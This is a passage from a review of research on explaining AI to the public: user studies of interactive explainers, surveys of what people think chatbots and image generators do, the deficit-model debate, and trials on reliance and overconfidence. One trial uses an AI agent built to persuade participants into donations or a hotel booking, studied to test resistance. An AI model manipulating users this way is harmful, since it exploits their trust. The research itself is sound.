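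PatchLens users got 7.44 of the 13 questions right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 1.22 runs from 2.78 in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Transformer Explainer could therefore be much better for this quiz, or the tools could be about equal, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

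The result also depends on a few people. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six participants, including four who had filled in the screening survey repeatedly and changed their stated AI background until they qualified. The team had good reasons to exclude them, but putting all six back reduces the gap from 1.22 questions to 0.54. In the earlier Transformer Explainer study, the researchers excluded more than six times as many participants.

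The wording of the quiz may have favoured Transformer Explainer. One question asks what happens inside a model when a user's prompt includes a few worked examples, and three of the four answers, including the correct one, mention the model's weights. Transformer Explainer uses the word "weights", but the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without this question, the gap is 0.91 out of 12.

Another question asks what a chatbot without web search did when it answered correctly, and its answer is debatable. The answer marked correct is that the chatbot generated the text from patterns and looked nothing up. One of the answers marked wrong is that it applied stored facts and rules memorised in training. But that answer fairly well describes what Anthropic's researchers found when they traced how a model got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. PatchLens users had just seen "France" and "Paris" appear in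 the middle of a model, so some may have chosen it for good reasons. This was one of the three topics on which they scored lowest, and one of three that account for nearly two thirds of the total gap.

The experiment also cannot show how much either tool taught, because nobody took the quiz beforehand and there was no group without a tool. Both groups scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing on every topic, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week, so they could have known many of the answers already.

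### What people did with the tools

The groups differed much more clearly in what they typed. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts that were not among the tool's examples, and Transformer Explainer users ran 27. All but one of those 27 just added words to the tool's default sentence.

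PatchLens and Transformer Explainer both accept any text, but that alone does not get people to experiment. Transformer Explainer opens with a prompt already in place, and nine of its users never ran another. PatchLens shows nothing until the user provides a prompt, and its tutorial includes 18 example prompts and suggests ideas for new ones. Many users kept the form of an example and changed the subject. One lesson uses false arithmetic to show that a model will continue a pattern in the prompt even when the pattern contradicts the facts. A participant applied the same idea to language with "Cats are made up of small mice" and asked the model to complete a similar sentence about dogs.

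This is a promising way to teach people to investigate a model, because the example gives them a question they can answer by experiment. But the people who wrote these prompts did not score higher on the quiz. They may have learned something the quiz didn't cover, such as how to design a fair comparison, or they may have enjoyed experimenting without learning much.

PatchLens users also rated their session as less mentally demanding, with a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer (p = 0.009). Both tools scored below the usual benchmark of 68 on a standard usability scale, with PatchLens at 59.1.

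Their written comments mention different difficulties:

| Difficulty mentioned | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or performing an action in the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge | 3 | 13 |
| Being confused or not understanding | 2 | 10 |
| Working out what the display means | 12 | 7 |

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that PatchLens users had trouble with the interface and Transformer Explainer users with the material. The first three rows support this, but the last makes it less clear, because a person who can't tell what a row, a layer or a cell represents may have trouble with the screen design, the idea of a layer, or both. The comments averaged only about 15 words per question, and the two researchers who sorted them into categories often disagreed at first. Still, the difference in vocabulary is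 large and has an obvious cause, since the PatchLens tutorial teaches very few technical terms, while Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and several others.

It may be best to use both tools. Lincroft and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people first learn the parts of a model with one tool and then change its internal states with the other, to test whether the terms from the first help them understand the displays in the second.

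### How many people an experiment needs

Lincroft and colleagues calculated that if the true difference were 2.20 questions, about 80 percent of studies like theirs would find a significant result.

The figure follows from the confidence interval, which is 2.78 + 0.34 = 3.12 questions wide. A 95 percent interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide (1.96 in each direction), so one standard error is 3.12 / 3.92, or about 0.80 questions. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or about 2.2 questions (2.8 × 0.80).

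The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so a study needs four times as many people to detect a difference half as large. To detect the observed difference of 1.22, it would need

(2.20 / 1.22)² ≈ 3.25

times as many people. That is 61 × 3.25, or roughly 200. If the true difference is 1.22, a study with 61 people would find it only about one time in three.

Even 200 may be too few, because 1.22 is only an estimate. If the true difference is 0.54, the result when the six excluded people are included, the calculation gives (2.20 / 0.54)² ≈ 16.6, or about 1,000 people. At the $12 that each participant received, 200 people would cost $2,400 and 1,000 would cost $12,000, before the recruitment website's fees. A research group could afford the smaller study fairly easily. Whether the larger one is worthwhile depends on how much a difference of about half a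 question out of 13 matters.

Small samples can also exaggerate the differences that studies find. With 30 people in a group, only a fairly large gap in scores is statistically significant, so a study that happens to overestimate the true gap is more likely to find a significant one. The advantage Cho and colleagues found for Transformer Explainer over blogs and videos may well be real but smaller than they measured.

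### Feeling informed and answering correctly

Three of these experiments both tested people's understanding and asked them to rate it. In each, the ratings alone would have been misleading about at least one comparison.

| Comparison | Rated understanding | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer and video, Cho and colleagues | About the same | Transformer Explainer higher |
| PatchLens and Transformer Explainer, Lincroft and colleagues | 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5 | 57 and 67 percent correct |
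| Before and after the interactive language-model tutorial, Zhao and colleagues | Rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5 | Fell |

The video viewers answered about as few questions correctly as the blog readers. But the blog readers rated their understanding significantly lower than the Transformer Explainer group did, while the video viewers did not, so the blog readers had a more realistic idea of how little they had learned. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted during the quiz to not remembering the details. Cho and colleagues call this illusory understanding and suggest that a smooth, coherent story leaves people feeling that they could explain the subject themselves.

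Interaction does not reliably prevent this. Cho and colleagues think that changing inputs and seeing the results may help people notice what they don't understand, and their own results fit that idea. But PatchLens users changed the most inputs and still rated their understanding slightly higher than the Transformer Explainer group did, despite answering fewer questions correctly. They gave these ratings just after the quiz, which should have reminded them of what they didn't know. The differences between these two groups in ratings and scores are uncertain, so they only raise the possibility that PatchLens makes people overconfident.

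Among people who used the same tool, those who rated themselves higher also tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer. A teacher could therefore use self-ratings as a rough guide to which students need help. They are much less useful for choosing between tools, because a tool can raise everyone's confidence without raising their scores. They also give little information about particular topics, since 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine.

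This affects how much weight to give the ratings of 4.29 for Diffusion Explainer and 2.91 for its blog post. When Cho and colleagues compared a similar tool with a similar blog post, the ratings and the quiz results agreed, so Diffusion Explainer probably teaches the guidance scale better than the blog post. But the size of the gap in ratings doesn't show how many more people could predict what the slider does.

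### After the session

All the tests took place in the same session as the learning, and Cho and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Lincroft and colleagues all acknowledge that they did not measure what people remembered later. Which group scores best can change over time, as it did within a week in the older experiment on software demonstrations. Video viewers in the Transformer Explainer study complained of forgetting details within the hour. Users of the tool might forget less because they had tried things themselves, but a delayed test would be needed to check this.

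The researchers also did not observe anyone using an ordinary chatbot or image generator afterward. Quiz questions direct people's attention to the relevant issue. A person who correctly picks "generated text" as the description of a model's claim to be 99 percent sure may still trust the same phrase a week later in advice about a tax return. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a chat interface shows none of what PatchLens displayed, so users would have to remember the lesson unprompted.

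No controlled experiment has tested what people learn from explainers of image generators, even immediately after use. Researchers could give one group Diffusion Explainer and another a blog post, wait a week, and then have everyone use an image generator that rewrites prompts before passing them to the model. Participants would change one word of a prompt and get a completely different picture, and the researchers would ask them why. Someone who remembered the explainer well might attribute the change to a new seed. That would be a reasonable guess for Stable Diffusion, but here the rewritten prompt might be the cause. The researchers could then let participants either fix the seed or view the rewritten prompt, and record which they try first.

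## Surveys and interviews on what the public knows about science and AI

Most people who use chatbots and image generators will never take part in an experiment or open an explainer, and those who do will already have ideas about how the software works. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 73 percent of American adults thought it extremely or very important for people to understand what AI is. Other surveys suggest that fewer than half could choose a correct description of how AI works.

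### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They published the full data, which the education researcher Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed:

| What the chatbot is doing | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
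| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

These shares add up to 100 percent, so they include no "don't know" answers. If everyone had picked at random, each answer would have got 25 percent, so many of the 28 percent who chose the correct answer may have guessed. The 45 percent for the database is too high for guessing alone to explain.

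Using chatbots did not seem to help. Among regular users, 27 percent chose word prediction and 44 percent chose the database. People did somewhat better on how a chatbot learns to write. On that question, 39 percent said it had read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought programmers had written rules for it.

The database answer is less wrong than it looks, because many chatbots can search the web and base their replies on what they find. The question did not distinguish the model from the product around it, so someone who had seen ChatGPT list the web pages it used could reasonably say that it looks things up.

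Mishra's worry that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much is plausible, but a survey taken two months later suggests that many people expect mistakes anyway. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 74 percent of 2,519 US adults agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68 percent rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 76 percent of Americans thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

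In the Searchlight survey, by contrast, only 51 percent knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Another 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. The two results are consistent if people know the problem but not the word for it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only about 40 percent said they knew what it means to say an AI is hallucinating, far fewer than knew that a confident answer can be wrong. A vocabulary test therefore understates what the public knows about the problem.

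These findings don't show whether the people who believe in the database are also the ones who trust chatbots most. To find out, researchers would have to compare each respondent's two answers within one survey.

The newest of these surveys, from the summer of 2026, is much less encouraging about how well people judge their own knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 percent of 5,154 US adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48 percent on average, about what they would get by guessing. Among daily AI users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent.

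Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The survey compared different people at one time, so confident people may just use AI more. Either way, using AI every day does not replace an explanation of how it works.

### Links as proof

Interviews give a better idea of how misunderstanding the mechanism affects what people do. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. The researchers also watched participants use chatbots on a shared screen.

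Most of these people took links under an answer as proof that the answer was accurate, and few opened the links every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian user described chatbots as "nothing but a library". Many assumed that the chatbot had read and understood its sources as a person would, so its answer matched them.

This mistake is more specific than believing that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. A chatbot with web search does fetch real pages, but a language model then writes the answer and can misstate what a page says. Someone who thinks the chatbot only retrieves information has no reason to expect that error. Telling them that chatbots only predict words would not help them much, because they can see links to the pages it fetched.

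The interviewees checked some answers, mostly when an answer contradicted what they already believed or a mistake would have serious consequences. A common method was to ask a second chatbot. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety and gives no percentages, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

### What people think an image generator does

People also commonly explain image generators as retrieval. For *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023) handed out flyers at a public science event in Finland in 2022, asking visitors to fill in an online survey at home. Of the 35 people who responded, most were students and 12 had used an image generator.

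One question asked how such a system works internally. Twenty-one people showed no strong understanding, and many of them wrote only that the system generates images. Those who had a theory most often said that the system retrieves images from a database. Thirteen people mentioned search engines, and eleven thought that the system combined existing pictures. One imagined that it would start with a photograph of a vase on a table and replace the vase with a cat.

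Only four people clearly separated training from use, and much of the confusion may come from missing this distinction. People who say the system retrieves pictures are right that it depends on a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. But Stable Diffusion's developers used those pictures during training, to adjust the model's weights, and the model does not look them up when somebody types a prompt.

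Zhang and Li (2024) interviewed 20 first-year students at a Chinese art college for *Confrontation or Acceptance*. Eight thought that an image generator copies patches of its training images and assembles them into a new picture, which they called "stitched corpses". The other twelve thought it learns patterns and produces new ones like them. Sixteen of the 20 believed the generator produces the picture directly and did not know about step-by-step denoising.

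The eight students who thought the model stitches existing images together strongly opposed AI images, which they saw as pieces of other artists' work put together without any morality. All 20 students, including the twelve who thought the model learns patterns, believed that developers train on artists' work without permission. A lesson on denoising that corrected the idea of stitching would remove one reason for opposing AI images, but not the concern about permission.

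The belief that a picture appears all at once made students uncomfortable because they saw no point at which an artist could intervene. An explainer could help, since someone who has watched a picture form over 50 steps can see why a program might start from an artist's sketch with some noise added.

Both studies were small and drew on narrow groups. A single researcher sorted the Finnish answers, which also date from a time when few people had used these tools. However, the same idea appeared again in 2026 among people with more experience.

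### What a short lesson changed

Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, studied 17 artists and hobbyists, 14 of whom had used image generators before. Ten agreed beforehand that they understood the inner workings of these tools. When participants explained how they thought the tools worked, five of the 17 said the AI searches for online images and combines them, and another five said it retrieves images from an existing dataset.

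Liu and colleagues do not say how many of the ten confident participants were among these ten, but with only 17 participants in total, at least three must have been. Four of the five participants who had used such tools ten times or more still gave one of the two retrieval accounts, including one with a background in computer science.

Some participants also blamed themselves when a picture came out wrong. One, who thought the AI had done its best, said, "It's all about the prompt". A person who believes this will keep rewriting the prompt when a new seed might have fixed the picture.

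Liu and colleagues surveyed 159 artists and hobbyists, whose most common reason for avoiding tutorials was confusing terminology. They therefore built Peek-Box, a comic-style lesson in plain language. It explains that a model learns a concept such as "living room" from patterns in many labelled pictures and may give some words in a prompt more weight than others. Flip cards show the pictures for different prompts.

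An early version had red dots that users could click to learn about the sofa or the rug in a picture. Two computer vision researchers objected that this made the model seem to reason object by object, so the team replaced the dots. The artists who tested the prototype cared more about a clear and engaging lesson. They also preferred comics to the realistic pictures the technical experts wanted, and the team chose comics.

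Each of the 17 participants completed two tasks with the lesson and two by experimenting without it. Sixteen said that the lesson helped them understand how the AI turns text into images. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.91 with the lesson and 3.36 without it. Average confusion was 2.33 with the lesson and 2.68 without it, and confidence hardly differed.

The comments are more informative than these ratings. One woman had believed that more detail in a prompt always produces more detail in the picture. After the lesson, when the model did not zoom in as she had instructed, she suggested that other words in the prompt had taken priority. This explanation is better than blaming her own wording, and she can test it.

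Another participant said before the lesson that the AI would "go around the web to look for pictures of dog". Afterwards he thought that too much information in a prompt could overload the AI and turn a person "into a mess", but this comment does not show whether he still believed that the AI searched the web. Liu and colleagues gave no knowledge test, so it is not known how many of the ten retrieval accounts participants still believed after the session.

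The confusion ratings are especially doubtful. One man rated himself "not confused" after a task in which his first few pictures were meant to show a cat but didn't. He later admitted he had been a little confused. Liu and colleagues suspect that some people wanted to seem competent in front of the researcher.

Four participants resisted the lesson because they thought guidance would limit their creativity, but one of them still wanted to recommend it to newcomers. Another participant saw no use in it, since knowing how the tool works "doesn't mean you can get better output". Designers can't assume that people who misunderstand image generators want to be corrected, and a lesson that starts from a flawed picture may reach more artists than one that starts from the architecture.

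### The deficit model

In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *The Public Understanding of Science*. It is usually called the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who led the group that wrote it. The report argued that better public understanding of science would make the country more prosperous and lead people to make better decisions, both at home and as citizens. It also said that scientists had a duty to communicate with the public.

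In 1988, British and American teams developed questions to measure what the public knew about science, and many later surveys reused them (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008, *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*). People judged whether statements such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria" were true or false. Scores were low in both Europe and the United States.

Many scientists and officials also concluded that people are suspicious of nuclear power or genetic engineering because they don't understand the science, and would be more favourable if they did. Critics later named this view the deficit model. The low scores are evidence that people lack knowledge, but not that more knowledge would produce more approval.

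Events in Britain made the second claim hard to defend. During the "mad cow disease" epidemic, ministers assured the public that beef was safe, but in 1996 they had to announce a probable link to a fatal human illness. People who had doubted the assurances had been right. In 2000, a House of Lords committee published *Science and Society*, which called for dialogue with the public instead of one-way instruction. After a government-sponsored debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, the organisers reported that people who learned more about the subject during the debate tended to become more worried.

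### How closely knowledge and approval go together

Allum and colleagues tested the link between knowledge and attitudes using the original data from 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. For each topic in each survey, they estimated how strongly higher knowledge scores went with more favourable attitudes, after allowing for age, sex and education. They then combined the 499 estimates in a single statistical model.

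The surveys showed a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science in general. By convention, a small correlation is about 0.1. At 0.1, someone who knew more science than 84 percent of people would on average be more favourable to it than about 54 percent. Even if knowledge caused the attitude, teaching facts would be a very slow way to win approval. The surveys can't show whether it does, since people who like science may also learn more about it.

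The correlation varied little between countries but more between topics. Allum and colleagues also review earlier work that shows why an overall correlation can mislead. In a British study by Evans and Durant, people who knew more science were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study, knowledgeable people had both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Learning more may make people's opinions firmer without determining whether they are favourable.

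Something similar may be true of AI. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to see its benefits.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The sociologist Brian Wynne criticized the deficit model in a different way. He interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, about the scientific advice they received after the Chernobyl accident. His best-known account of the interviews is *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

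In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills. Ministers first played down the danger, then in June banned the sale and slaughter of sheep from the area. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, because they thought the caesium already in the sheep would soon pass out of their bodies and the soil would trap the rest. After three weeks, the levels were still too high, so the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions in the area ended in 2012.

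The scientists had given their advice with great confidence, but they based it on what they knew about clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soils, in which caesium remains available to the grass and the sheep eat it again.

The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew. In one trial, they spread a mineral called bentonite on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce the contamination of sheep grazing there. Farmers pointed out that the results would mean little, because hill sheep are used to roaming open ground and do badly when fenced in. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the trial for much the same reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had warned them.

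Many farmers also suspected the Sellafield nuclear site, which is close to the affected hills and had a serious fire in 1957. Officials said they could distinguish Chernobyl's caesium from older contamination, but Wynne reports that only about half of the caesium later turned out to be from Chernobyl. The secrecy after the 1957 fire gave the farmers good reason to be suspicious, even if they couldn't have explained how caesium is measured.

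Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice partly by whether the institution giving it has been honest before, admits uncertainty, and listens to those who know the local conditions. Teaching the farmers radiochemistry would not have restored their trust, because their complaint was about how the ministry had behaved.

Generalising from this case to the whole public is risky. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argued that the farmers were experts without certificates. They knew sheep and hills from a lifetime of work, which doesn't show that anybody's opinion on caesium is as good as a scientist's. Similarly, an illustrator may know better than an image generator's developers whether a picture imitates her style, but this expertise doesn't tell her how the software made it.

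The soil mistake also has a close parallel in explanations of AI. The claim that a chatbot looks nothing up is true of GPT-2 but false of a product that searches the web. A user who is confidently told this and then sees her chatbot open five websites may well stop believing the explainer.

### Knowledge and trust together

After Wynne's work, survey researchers still held that knowledge mattered. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in Society*, objected that the debate had split by method, with surveys associated with the deficit model and interviews with its critics. They used survey data to test ideas from both sides and found that knowledge was clearly important for people's attitudes, but that it interacted with other influences in ways a simple deficit model doesn't allow for.

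This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. The farmers lost confidence partly because they knew enough to see that the bentonite trial was badly designed. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can rely only on the institution's reputation.

In Rutgers' U.S. survey, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent between late 2024 and August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence barely moved. Knowledge can hardly explain these shifts, because the two groups are very unlikely to have learned opposite things about how language models work. They more likely reacted to who was running the companies and the government, though the survey doesn't establish the cause.

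For explainers, this means that public approval is the wrong goal. Helping artists and policymakers follow arguments about image generators is a good reason to teach them how the software works, whether or not they end up liking it. An artist who gives up the theory of stitched pictures and still opposes unlicensed training has gained from the lesson. Her objection is now harder to dismiss. (Whether an explanation changes how far people rely on an AI's answers is a separate matter, which needs experiments.)

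### Beliefs that an explainer could correct

Several of the common misconceptions concern the mechanism itself, and existing tools already have the means to address most of them:

| Belief | Where it appeared | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers wrote rules for how a chatbot writes | 33% in the Searchlight survey | A view of training, as in AnimatedLLM |
| A chatbot looks up a finished answer | 45% in the Searchlight survey | Live inference on a sentence the user has invented |
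| An image generator finds existing pictures and may combine them | 10 of the 17 artists and hobbyists | A model that works with the internet switched off |
| The picture appears in one go | 16 of the 20 art students | The denoising loop in Diffusion Explainer |
| A bad picture means a bad prompt | Several of the 17 artists and hobbyists | The same prompt with different seeds |

Diffusion Explainer is poorly suited to correcting the belief that AI models retrieve stored content, because the page itself fetches a stored picture when a user chooses a prompt and a seed. A sceptical visitor who noticed this could take it as confirmation. Transformer Explainer is better suited, because users can type sentences that nobody has written before.

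A simple calculation would also help people see that Stable Diffusion can't contain a library of everything it was trained on. It has hundreds of millions of weights, and its developers trained it on billions of pictures, so it has less than one weight per picture. Even the compressed latent of a single picture takes 16,384 numbers. The model can still have memorised some pictures, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data, and the memorised pictures are the ones that matter in a copyright case. An honest explainer would mention both facts, since it is wrong to say either that the model never copies or that it only copies.

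For chatbots, the most useful correction would be to show retrieval and generation as separate steps. The display could first show the text of a web page entering the model's input, then the model writing its answer one token at a time. The user could change a date on the page and see whether the answer changed with it. She could also look for cases where the page was right and the answer was wrong, errors that CNTI's interviewees did not expect.

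### Questions that the mechanism does not answer

No diagram of a model would show much of what people in these studies wanted to know. Li and colleagues presented 960 Americans with short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso makes something up; in another, it answers a question about current events with long extracts from a paywalled article. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of those caused by the developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected its data.

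Explainers that start from a trained model also have this gap. One artist in the study by Liu and colleagues was not worried about copyright because he wrongly assumed that developers train on open-source images. He could have understood denoising perfectly without discovering his mistake, because it was about what companies had done.

Some people asked good questions of this kind without prompting. An American interviewed by CNTI wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each source, in case the chatbot was relying 70 percent on Fox News. Another worried that a chatbot might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. The first question is hard even for researchers to answer, because a language model doesn't record how much each source contributed. The second is about a business arrangement, which the company could simply disclose.

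Other questions, like the farmers', are about institutions. Only 29 percent of the people surveyed by Eom and colleagues agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest, and only about 25 percent thought the systems were transparent about how they produce content. A clear explainer might raise the second figure, but it should not raise the first, because a model's architecture doesn't show whose interests the company put first when it chose the training data, the hidden instructions and the price.

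In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent of adults said that employers should disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. A rejected applicant who has learned how a language model predicts tokens still can't tell whether the employer used one to evaluate her application, what instructions the employer gave it, or whether a person checked the result.

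## Experiments on trust, reliance and overconfidence after an explanation

Someone who has learned how a chatbot works still has to decide whether to follow each of its answers. Researchers call this behaviour reliance, and it is appropriate when people follow correct answers and reject wrong ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry may distrust a chatbot and copy its answer anyway, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

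### Four minutes of reading, two hours of practice

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school eight mathematical puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Beforehand, 19 students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT predicts the next token, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the general introduction.

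| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The small drop in following wrong advice could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the text might have reduced it by up to 27 percentage points or increased it by up to 13. The rise in ignoring right advice was statistically significant (p = 0.025), even though students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

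The design may exaggerate the harm. Students first had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's solution, and those who declined then chose from four answers that did not include ChatGPT's. A student who declined because she wanted to work out the puzzle herself could not choose ChatGPT's answer, even if she reached it on her own. The study may therefore have counted some students as ignoring good advice when they only wanted to solve the puzzle themselves.

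Across both groups, students rejected a chatbot's wrong solution 69 times, but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Spotting a chatbot's mistake and solving the problem are different skills, and a lesson on token prediction doesn't directly teach either.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six pupils attended and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models write and why they fail. In small groups, pupils then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt.

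Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5 percent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent in the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt.

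The workshop seems to have taught pupils how to revise a prompt as well as when to doubt one. In the group without it, pupils who replaced a good prompt tended to end up with worse answers, presumably because they dropped something important. This did not happen in the workshop group, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

School timetables determined which classes got the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Pupils in the workshop group were counted only if they were present on two days, while the others had to be present on only one, which could have left more conscientious pupils in the workshop group. The other group had no lesson at all, so the comparison can't separate the effect of explaining language models from the effect of the practice.

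### What the lessons taught

Earlier trials with laypeople also conflict with the Estonian result. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of reliance error. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people followed a model less when it was wrong if they had been warned that it performs worse on data unlike its training data. Both trials used simulated AI systems, whereas people already know ChatGPT and may have firmer habits with it.

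Chiang and Yin (2022) tested tutorials more directly in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, varying whether a tutorial was interactive and how much it covered. Tutorials helped some people, notably those already good at the task. This fits the puzzle results, since a reason to doubt an answer is little help to a person who can't judge it. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) similarly found that undergraduates who knew more about programming relied on AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37). These students may have understood AI better, or just been able to check its suggestions.

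Telling people which requests are risky is a more modest aim, and one trial suggests it works. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) studied 592 Australian ChatGPT users without university degrees. Some watched an animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, some saw the same messages as images, and the rest saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

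| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier questions, such as interpreting a blood test | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Safer questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |

This is the pattern a teacher would hope for, because people became more cautious only where caution was useful. But the trial measured what they intended to do minutes after being told what was risky, and they may act differently later, when they are worried about a test result.

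In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built and tested LLMimic, the closest thing to an interactive explainer in these trials. Users spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predict tokens, imitate example answers and choose between responses to earn a reward, and a score shows how well they are learning. The 274 American participants either used LLMimic or watched a video on the history of AI, then talked to an AI agent that tried to persuade them. The agent asked for a charity donation, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended a featured hotel.

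LLMimic lowered users' odds of being persuaded by 42 percent compared with the video. If the agent persuaded 50 of every 100 people who had watched the video, it would persuade about 37 of every 100 LLMimic users. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1 to 66 percent. No real money changed hands, but participants were told to act as if it did.

It is also unclear why LLMimic worked. Users rated their own AI literacy higher, but neither this rating nor their trust in AI predicted whether the agent persuaded them. The tutorial included examples of manipulative messages and emotional appeals, so people may have learned to recognise a sales pitch without using what they had learned about training. Users were less easily persuaded in all three scenarios, including the one about donating to Save the Children.

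A general warning about AI text had less effect. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation, a method from misinformation research that warns people in advance and explains how they might be misled. In their first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants read a 174-word passage on why AI writing can be biased or false, then a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about tax. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced this influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it entirely.

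| Lesson | Content | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute text, Puppart and Aru | Mechanism, limits, tips | Following right and wrong advice | Ignored more right advice |
| Two-hour workshop, Clerc and colleagues | Mechanism, limits, practice in checking | Prompts, follow-up questions, judgements | Improved |
| Animation or images, Ayre and colleagues | Limits, by type of health question | Intentions | More cautious about risky questions only |
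| 15-minute role play, Fan and colleagues | Training, persuasion techniques | Giving in to an AI agent | Less often persuaded, for good causes too |
| 174-word warning, Spearing and colleagues | Why AI text can mislead | Trust, agreement with an article | Trust fell, agreement did not |

No trial in the table taught the mechanism alone, so none can show how much the mechanism contributed. Judgement improved most clearly when people practised checking or learned where a system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The second finding comes from a single study, which is weak support for a design rule.

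### Distrust and discernment

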